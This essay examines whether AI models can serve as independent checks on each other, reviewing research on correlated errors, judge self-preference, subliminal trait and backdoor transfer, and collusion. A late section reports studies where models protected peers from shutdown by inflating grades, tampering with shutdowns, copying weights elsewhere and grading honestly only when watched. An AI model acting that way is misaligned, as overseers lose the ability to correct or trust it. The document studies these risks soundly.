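A party ties officials together in several ways, and at least three things could tie AI systems together. Models may make the same mistakes, share preferences that lead one to grade another's work too kindly, and protect one another from correction or shutdown. Models can make the same mistakes without any loyalty to one another if they share a blind spot, like the one in the online shop's refund checks.

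### How often two checkers miss the same fault

Suppose two checkers each miss a given fault with probability *m*. The correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0 if they miss faults independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. The chance that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

The first term is the overlap in mistakes that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap that occurs when the two systems' errors are correlated. If each checker misses 10% of faults, both miss 1% of faults when the correlation *r* is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 8.2% when it is 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker catches 45% of the faults the first one misses, while an independent checker would catch 90%.

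Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the version for checkers with different miss rates:

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)) × √(*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

A less similar checker may be no improvement if it misses more faults. Suppose the shop replaces an auditor whose misses correlate with the reviewer's at 0.5. The new auditor's correlation is only 0.3, but it misses 20% of faults instead of 10%. Then 5.6% of faults get past both checkers, slightly more than before.

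### Programs written separately

Engineers encountered correlated errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this method with 27 programmers at two universities, all working from one specification for a missile-defence program. On a million test cases, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

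Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI agents from several developers to write programs in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed an initial screening. In 429 of the million test cases, two or more of these 48 programs failed together, compared with about 115 cases expected by chance. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which all the agents had to interpret.

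Majority voting still helped a great deal, although correlated errors made the extra programs less valuable. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times, and more than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from the same model with programs from different models, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from one model, the figure fell below 30%.

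### The same wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests allow a more precise comparison, because two models can both be wrong and still choose different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random wrong choices |
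|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues compared these ratings with their own and again found correlated errors.

They then separated the factors that might explain why some pairs agreed more than others. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture, the basic design of the network, raised it by 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more, and agreement fell by about 2 points for each standard deviation increase in the size gap. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more than two models of average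 accuracy.

Accuracy mattered far more on HELM, where the same comparison gives nearly 14 points, while sharing a developer added only 2.2. HELM includes more of the large companies' own models but lacks consistent data on architecture and size, so the effect of accuracy may partly reflect other traits these models share.

Models from different developers can also give the same wrong answers. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

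Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked more closely at accuracy. Accurate models agree often simply because they are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. A standard correction is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

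If the two models' results actually match on 91% of questions, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Independent models would score 0. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, has the same form but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives every option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a confident one.

Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but the researchers could not identify its cause. This makes it harder to find an independent checker, because the models accurate enough for the job also tend to make the most similar mistakes.

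### What three forecasts are worth

Models from rival developers also make similar errors when they predict events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with outcomes that were already known. Spiro defined each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the three models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

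Averaging several forecasts helps because their errors partly cancel, but correlated errors cancel less. If *n* estimates have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth roughly

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Three estimates correlated at 0.78 are therefore worth 3 ÷ 2.56, or about 1.2.

This correlation can't be used in the formula for misses, because every forecaster's error includes the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have identical errors, and so a correlation of 1, although neither had overlooked anything. Some of the models' correlation must likewise come from events nobody could have foreseen. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which suggests the models are unusually alike, but those figures come from other research.

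Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data, since some questions closed as far back as 2019. Spiro flagged the 154 questions on which all three models gave the correct outcome a probability above 95%. Removing them raised the average correlation only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.78. This filter would miss questions whose answers were in only one model's training data. Those questions would tend to make the models look less alike than they are, because only that model's error would shrink.

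*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares rough numerical estimates from different small models with repeated estimates from the same model. Errors correlated at 0.59 between different models and 0.91 within a single model. By the formula, 30 answers from different models are worth about 1.7 independent answers, and 30 from one model are worth about 1.1. Asking one model repeatedly therefore adds almost nothing, and in this case using different models added only a little more.

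### Panels of newer models

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the same formula to answers that are either right or wrong. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

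An answer counts as "wrong" in this test if it differs from the majority answer of 100 people. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings.

The most recent comparison is *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers, chose the better of two responses in 400 cases with trusted answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, the formula for misses gives a 4.8% chance that both are wrong at that correlation, compared with 0.6% if they were independent.

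Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between leading models and small open-weight ones. The errors of the two kinds of model look nearly independent, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. Applying the formula to the average accuracies suggests that a leading model and a small one would both be wrong in about 5% of cases, much the same as two leading models from different developers. The mixed pair would also disagree in about 35% of cases, compared with 11% for the two leading models, and someone would have to settle each disagreement.

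With three or more checkers, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all of them miss the same fault. Suppose three checkers each miss 10 faults in 100, and every pair has 5 misses in common. If those are the same 5 faults for every pair, all three checkers miss them, but if each pair shares a different 5, no fault gets past all three. The correlation between any two checkers is 0.44 in both cases.

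Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that language models all fail together more often than the correlations between pairs of them suggest. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models tested got the same 17 wrong (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from those correlations. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would make every correct model look wrong. But voting among the models could not have produced the right answer to any problem they all truly got wrong.

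### How much a shared developer adds

Several of these studies compare related models with less closely related ones. The table gives the average correlation of their errors.

| Study and task | More closely related | Less closely related |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 0.91, same model | 0.59, different models |
| Mixed questions (Chen) | 0.53, same family | 0.46, different families |
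| Harder questions (Chen) | 0.40, same family | 0.38, different families |
| Choosing the better response (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.40, same developer | 0.42, different developers |
| True-or-false claims (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36, same family | 0.26, different families |

Two copies of the same model share many more mistakes than two different models do. Coming from the same family or developer increases the overlap between different models much less, and sometimes not measurably. Models from competing developers already make many of the same mistakes, so a developer's name is a weak guide to a model's mistakes, unlike a party label, which strongly predicts how a senator will vote.

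Pairing models whose errors are less correlated may catch few extra errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share depended about as much on how often each model was wrong as on whether they were wrong together.

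The text that models produce may predict shared mistakes better than their origin does. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed pairs of responses from 38 models. If two responses take up much less space compressed together than separately, they share patterns. Models with fewer shared patterns gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets of test questions, although the relationship was modest. Majority votes among five models chosen for having fewer shared patterns gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes among similarly accurate groups chosen at random.

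Models can also be related because one learned from another's output, a process called distillation. The cleanest experiment on this used physics software, not language models. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), small "student" networks learned to classify sprays of particles with or without a larger "teacher". In all 30 pairings, the student trained with a teacher repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without one. It also made fewer mistakes overall, so a developer may have good reason to accept the repeated ones.

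A student model doesn't always inherit the errors of the teacher model used to train it. *ErrOPD* (2026) examines a method in which the student produces its own answers and is trained toward those the teacher prefers. When a student already made a particular error in at least 0.11% of its answers, training raised that rate to at least half the teacher's within 42 steps. Students that made the error in 0.05% of answers or fewer did not pick it up. Another model had a different threshold. A plausible reason for the threshold is that the teacher can't reinforce an error that almost never appears in the student's answers.

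Shared training text could explain why unrelated models make the same mistakes. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked models from four developers 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. About 44% of those errors concerned whether a script had a religious use, and the models said yes too often. Fukui attributes the shared errors to training text that all four had in common. This seems likely, but the study did not vary the training text, so it can't rule out other causes.

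### Hard questions and the baseline for chance

Jo, Garg and Raghavan object in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that correlations like these depend on what researchers expect independent models to do. The simplest baseline uses only each model's accuracy, but two models with nothing in common will still fail together if some questions are harder than others.

Suppose that 80 of 100 faults are so easy that neither checker ever misses them, and that each checker independently misses each of the remaining 20 half the time. On average, each checker will miss 10 faults, including 5 that the other also misses. The correlation between their misses is again 0.44, even though the checkers share no particular weakness.

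A fault that both checkers miss does the shop the same damage whatever the reason, but the reason affects which remedy will work. An auditor from another developer may catch the faults if the checkers share a weakness that other models lack, but will probably miss them too if they are simply hard to detect.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the Hugging Face and HELM data with a baseline that accounted for how difficult each question was and how tempting each wrong answer was. Most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of answers look independent, so researchers have to decide in advance what the baseline should account for.

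Other attempts to control for difficulty left much more of the correlation in place. Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions. In Kohli's main test, difficulty explained 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and the sentences people disagree about may not be the ones that are hard for models.

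A question's difficulty is hard to define without reference to a group of models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. On many questions, most of the models chose the same wrong answer. Researchers could call those questions difficult or say that the models share a misconception.

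The measured correlation also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed almost uncorrelated, because the method treated whatever was hard for those models as hard in general. The correlation appeared as the researchers added models from other developers. Very similar models can therefore seem independent when they are compared only with each other.

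The results were clearer in the more varied Hugging Face collection. Even after allowing for difficulty, the models formed two clusters. These followed the models' origins, including their contributors and model families, more closely than overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects, neither of which matched the clusters. Jo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the similarity in that collection is real.

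## Whether related AI models share preferences and protect one another

The reviewer in the online shop might approve the refund software despite noticing its flaw, because the reviewer was trained to rate that style of code highly. Or it might leave the flaw out of its report because disclosing it could get the other copy shut down.

### Telling favouritism from good judgement

Developers often use a language model as a "judge" to grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that models could tell their own text from other text and tended to favour their own. After further training, the models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more, as Long and Teplica (2025) recount in *The AI in the Mirror*.

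That result started the research on self-preference, but a strong model may choose its own answer because it is better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show how badly this can mislead. They used four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers, so any favouritism was toward related models.

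Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge, so that differences in answer quality would not be mistaken for bias. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of their comparisons before the Qwen judge and 54.4% before the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Yi's answers won 49.7% before the Yi judge and 42.1% before the others, also a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest, so simply comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gave a different result, a 16-point bias for the Qwen judge and none for the Yi judge.

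Two human graders, who didn't know which model wrote each answer, agreed on a verdict for 266 comparisons. Adding their verdicts to the analysis barely changed the estimated bias, so a hidden difference in quality probably doesn't explain it. The AI judges found each word or word fragment in a related model's answer about twice as predictable, on average, as in an unrelated model's. Adjusting for this familiarity reduced the estimated bias by 61%, although a correlation can't prove that familiarity caused the favouritism.

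Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the judges' choice of winner in 55.4% of comparisons, so the order often mattered more than the model family.

Other attempts to remove the effect of quality give mixed results. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) used models of matched ability as a baseline for the errors a judge makes when it is unsure. This removed almost 99% of the apparent self-preference on average on a set of mathematics problems, but seven of 11 models still showed a significant bias on a broad multiple-choice test. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested four models that were revising work a program could check, and found little or no self-preference.

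*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that AI judges favoured their own answers over those of comparably good models, even when marking against lists of specific requirements. Giving the judge more time to reason did not reduce the bias.

### Judges that mark their relatives down

Some models judge their own answers more harshly than equally good answers from other models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models as judges on pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers, nine were biased against their own, and three showed no measurable bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, scoring 0.307 on a scale where zero means no bias, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most biased against its own, at −0.229.

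Judges from the same family can also favour their relatives in one test and rate them lower than other judges do in another. Awuni and colleagues' Qwen judge favoured Qwen, but in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge gave its own family a win rate 2.78% below what the other judges gave it. Gemma and Llama judges in that study gave their own families win rates 3.80% and 2.63% higher than the other judges did. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges raised the scores of their relatives but that Llama and Mistral judges did not.

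*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to grade language models' explanations of how parts of a neural network work. For the quality of the descriptions, GPT-5.4 gave its own explanations 0.48, while Gemini 3.1 gave them 0.58. For accuracy, each judge rated its own company's model 0.05 or 0.06 higher than the other judge did. Neither pattern changed the overall ranking much.

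We can't yet reliably predict from a model's family whether a judge will grade it too leniently or too harshly. But giving a related model's essay a low score is a smaller step than reporting its misconduct, and a judge that grades style harshly could still fail to report sabotage.

### A preference for machine-written work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested in a November round met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

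That comparison is between a model's writing and a person's, so the preference could be for the model's own work or for machine-written work in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) supports the second explanation, because it found that models all preferred model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. It also cites work by Ross and others on which web content Gemini, GPT and Claude prefer. Between 79% and 84% of the rules that described those preferences were common to all three, and rules specific to one system added only 1% to 8%.

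If this is right, all the models would belong to the same "party" when the choice is between a person's work and a machine's, so an auditor model from another developer would remove little of the bias.

### A judge and the models trained on its output

A model acting as a judge can also favour a model that learned from its text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The students started as base models, which reduced the chance that they had already picked up another model's habits. The students then answered questions from two public tests, and the larger models judged which student did better.

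To measure the bias, Li and colleagues compared how often a student won before its own teacher with how often it won before the rival teacher:

(win rate from own teacher − average of the two win rates) ÷ average of the two win rates.

They averaged this over the two students. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student's answer 60% of the time and Gemini picks that student's answer 40% of the time. The average is 50%, so the score for that student is (60 − 50) ÷ 50, or 20%. A score of zero would mean that neither teacher picked its own student more often than the other teacher did. Both teachers judge the same answers, so better answers from one student do not by themselves produce a positive score.

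With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With a larger Qwen student, the scores were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%, in the same order. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, in which case each would rate the other's student about as highly as its own.

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers, using GPT and Gemini models and the Mistral student.

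| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer had learned from the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series | 2.8% |

A judge favoured a student almost as strongly when the student had learned from the judge indirectly, through another model. Sharing only a developer produced very little bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both come from OpenAI, but GPT-3.5 Turbo showed little apparent preference for GPT-4o's student.

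The judges did not seem to recognise their own students' answers, doing no better than about chance when Li and colleagues asked them to identify them. A small program trained to identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of their origin. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and changing only the wording reduced it to 11.2%. The bias was also weaker on mathematics than on writing and programming, where people can reasonably disagree about which answer is better.

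These scores show that judges differ, but not which judge is wrong. Li and colleagues therefore also examined pairs of answers that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a model that had learned from GPT-4. GPT-4 wrongly chose that model's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected it.

### How a trait can pass through unrelated data

Style at least leaves traces that a reader might notice. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a kind of inheritance that is much harder to see, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) set out the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*:

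1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They train a student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these replies.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student was trained only on numbers, but it may answer "cat" far more often than before. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the teacher had a preference for wolves. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, and the student in 50.4%.

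Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which makes the teacher more likely to mention cats and slightly changes the numbers it produces. Training the student to produce the same numbers shifts its internal activity in the same direction, so the student also acquires the liking for cats.

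Blank and colleagues checked this by removing the shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, which eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student. Students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers did not develop the shift. In a different model, the same change in numbers may correspond to another internal shift or to nothing meaningful. When Blank and colleagues applied an OLMo model's shift for a trait, the OLMo model became worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with that trait.

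Abilities can pass this way as well as tastes. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher learned to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy and then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions. A student from the same base model, trained on those answers, became markedly better at counting letters. In a second version of the experiment it scored 59.8%, compared with 26.6% for a control student trained on the original model's answers. A student built on Nemotron, a different base model, gained almost nothing, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for its control.

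### How much depends on a shared base model

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested which part of a shared origin matters. The study compared small models that shared their starting values (the random numbers that training then adjusts), the order of their training text, both or neither. Student models were trained on number lists written by a teacher model that had been modified to favor a particular animal, and control students were trained on lists from the unmodified model.

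| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting numbers only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither, and a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The rise is in the probability that the student model names the animal. Transfer between unrelated models therefore did occur, but it was usually tiny, which may be why earlier experiments missed it.

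Ancestry mattered less under a different training method, in which the student wrote its own text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word. Related pairs had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers commonly use methods of this kind to train small models from large ones.

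The effect may also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the student and left the original network unchanged, but not when they trained the whole network. It also usually weakened or disappeared when the instructions in the final test differed from those in training. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with its usual opening instruction, but in only 12.9% without it. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training a whole network, but in a very small model. Subliminal learning is well established in the laboratory, but its importance in commercial training is much less certain.

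It still gives the shop a reason to ask about more than the developer's name. Two companies can build products on the same open-weight base model, so a reviewer and an auditor with different brands may be closely related. A company might also train its auditor on text from the system it will audit, after removing everything that looks suspicious. If that system tended to overlook certain refunds, the filtered text could in principle pass that tendency on to the auditor. Most of the experiments test harmless preferences for animals, but *Beyond Owls* reports that backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, can transfer too.

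### Models that are told they are playing themselves

Shared tastes are not the same as cooperation. Long and Teplica tested cooperation with a game in which two players receive 10 points in each of 20 rounds and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6 and the players split it equally, so with contributions of *C* from one player and *T* in total, that player ends the round with

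(10 − *C*) + 1.6*T*/2.

A player gets back 0.8 points for each point they give, so a selfish player gives nothing. But if both players give everything, each ends the round with 16 points instead of 10.

GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The researchers told each model either that it faced "another AI agent", with no further detail, as a control, or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told the models to favour the common good, to favour their own payoff, or neither, and ran 100 games for each combination. In a second study, they reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models of their opponent's identity every round, and no longer asked for their reasoning. The table shows how the average contribution changed when a model believed it was playing itself.

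| Model | Both told to favour the common good, first study | Same, second study | Both told to be selfish, first study | Same, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

If models were loyal to their copies, they should give them more in every case. In the first study, every model gave less to a supposed copy when both players were meant to be cooperative, and more when both were meant to be selfish. With the new instructions, most of the effect disappeared and some of it reversed. The reminders may have been partly responsible, since Sonnet 4 sometimes mentioned them in its reasoning and took them as a hint to reconsider its strategy.

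In a third study, four real copies of a model played together for 50 games in each condition. Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more when it was told it was playing with copies of itself and instructed to favour the common good. When instructed to be selfish, Qwen3 also contributed more if told about the copies, while Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant change.

The players in that study were copies of the same model whether or not they were told so, so the label alone produced the differences. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites a similar effect in grading, where Roytburg and others found that simply labelling an answer as the judge's own changed its score. Long and Teplica's design lacks a condition in which the model is given the name of another specific model, so it is hard to say whether a model responds to its own name or to any name at all.

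### Sparing another model from shutdown

In 2026, researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses gave seven AI models tasks that would lead to another AI system's shutdown if carried out as instructed. According to the technology news site DIGIT, nobody had told the models to protect the other system or given them a reason to. All seven still acted to prevent its shutdown in some tests. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM 4.7.

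Researchers use the term peer preservation for an AI model acting to keep another model from being shut down. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some models inflated a weak model's grades to keep it above the threshold for shutdown. Others interfered with the shutdown or copied the other model's weights, the numbers that make it up, to another computer. In some cases, a model graded accurately when it thought people were watching and inflated the grades when it thought they were not, so an inspection it knew about would not reveal the inflation.

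The seven models come from six developers, so the behaviour is not peculiar to one company's training. But this does not show whether models protect related models more than unrelated ones. To find out, researchers would need to test the same model with a peer from its own family and with an equally capable peer from another developer, keeping everything else unchanged. If the model protected the related peer more, that would look like partisanship. Equal protection would be worse in one respect, because a company could not avoid the problem by using an auditor model from another developer.

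In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang places the behaviour in a sequence that begins with models resisting changes to their goals and continues with blackmail by models facing replacement. The sequence organises earlier findings but does not establish that the behaviours have a common cause.

According to *im sorry hal i cant say that* (2026), an essay on a Duke University site, the researchers stress that their results do not imply friendship or sentience. Models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about people who refuse to betray a companion, and a model tested on shutting down a colleague may simply be continuing that kind of story. If so, models should protect each other less often when the same task is described in dull administrative language.

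Developers also train models to avoid causing harm, and a model may treat deleting another AI as harm. If so, it should be about as reluctant to destroy other valuable things, such as the only copy of a scientific database. Familiar style could explain some of the inflated grades, but it can hardly explain why a model would copy another's weights to a different computer. Long and Teplica's second study shows that new wording can remove most of an effect that looked like a response to kinship.

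## What would make one AI system an independent check on another

Senators have careers to protect, voters to please and sometimes reasons to break with their party, but AI models have none of these in the same form. A developer can also retrain a model, run thousands of identical copies of it and change what all of them do with a single instruction. These differences make related models worse than members of the same party at checking one another in some ways, and potentially better in others.

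### How models differ from politicians

The Epstein petition succeeded because four of the 219 House Republicans signed it. Copies of one model are unlikely to include a similar group of dissenters. Their answers vary a little, because each copy sees different material and models choose their words partly at random, but a flaw in training affects them all. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) compares this to common-mode failure in reliability engineering, in which backups share the defect of the part they back up. A skewed guideline for grading answers can affect the model everywhere it is used.

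Party leaders have to win over or threaten members one at a time, and they sometimes fail. A developer can instruct every copy of an AI system to ignore a certain kind of problem, or accidentally train them all to do so. For example, if the staff who grade an AI auditor dislike false alarms, it may learn to raise few alarms of any kind. The auditor also has nothing like a judge's life tenure, since the company whose work it criticises can usually switch it off. And no election forces the company to hand the auditing to someone else.

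On the other hand, a model can't lose an election for reporting a fault, as a member of Congress might for criticizing a president of the same party. A developer can train it specifically to find faults, and a fix reaches every copy as quickly as the flaw did. Researchers can also run a checker on thousands of cases, change one detail and run it again, whereas they can't repeat Clinton's impeachment trial with a Republican president to see whether senators would vote differently.

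Adding copies of an AI system does not by itself divide power. *AuthorityLens* (2026) scores each party in an AI system by the outcomes it can bring about, splitting the credit when two parties must act together. Google's Gemini agent scored 0.916 when it could act with almost no review. When a second model had to approve most of its actions, the agent scored 0.468 and the reviewer 0.450. But when OpenAI's Codex agent created helper agents, its own score stayed the same however many it created, because it didn't need their approval. The score covers only what Madison called means, so a reviewer that approved every action would still score 0.450.

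### Madison's ideas applied to AI

The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* expresses the hope that a variety of AI systems will reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post replying to the book, objects that the constitution "depends on politicians having limited ability to collude with each other". AI systems might collude more easily, perhaps by exchanging internal representations instead of words or by reading each other's code. People could then face something like a government with no opposition. Levinson and Pildes had a similar worry, but about officials who already want the same things and so don't need to strike a deal.

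*AgentCity* (2026) gives AI agents, software and humans separate branches. Agents set budgets and deadlines, software carries out the resulting rules, and humans judge disputes and control how the agents are evaluated. If the humans don't respond to a warning, automatic rules can freeze the suspect work. The design puts the final check outside the models, which seems sensible. *AgentCity* also recommends using models from several providers.

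*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes spreading power on a larger scale, among AI, people, states and businesses. Communities could, for example, refuse to have AI deployed in their area. Levinson and Pildes's objection applies here too. A regulator, the company it regulates and a residents' group opposing both may all overlook the same problem if they take advice from the same model.

Other proposals rely on diversity among the systems. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* reports an argument that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible, and that competing systems could balance and correct one another. A forum post, *Preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory*, describes powerful AI guardians that would watch each other, provided each is developed and trained separately. But separate training would not make them independent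 if they learned from the same web pages.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) lists seven principles for AI institutions, including divided functions and a plurality of viewpoints. Törnberg proposes testing the principles on matched populations of agents that work under different rules. A variant of this experiment could keep the rules fixed and vary how closely the agents are related, which would test directly whether related agents act like members of one party.

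### Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion

The engineer Eric Drexler has made a detailed case that designers can stop AI systems from colluding. In a 2022 essay he took on the view that several superintelligent systems would inevitably act as one, so that using many would be no safer than using one. He argued that collusion depends on circumstances that designers largely control. It becomes harder when:

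- many systems would have to take part
- one defector is enough to spoil the scheme
- the systems have different histories and opposed objectives
- they can communicate only through a few limited channels
- each makes a single decision, with little view of what the others do
- they don't share knowledge of their strategic situation

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument and adds that designers have other, practical reasons to create such conditions. For example, a varied group of critics should improve the answers even if nobody is worried about collusion. The online shop's three copies do badly by this standard because they are few and have the same history. One honest auditor could expose the reviewer, but a copy of the reviewer is poorly suited to that role.

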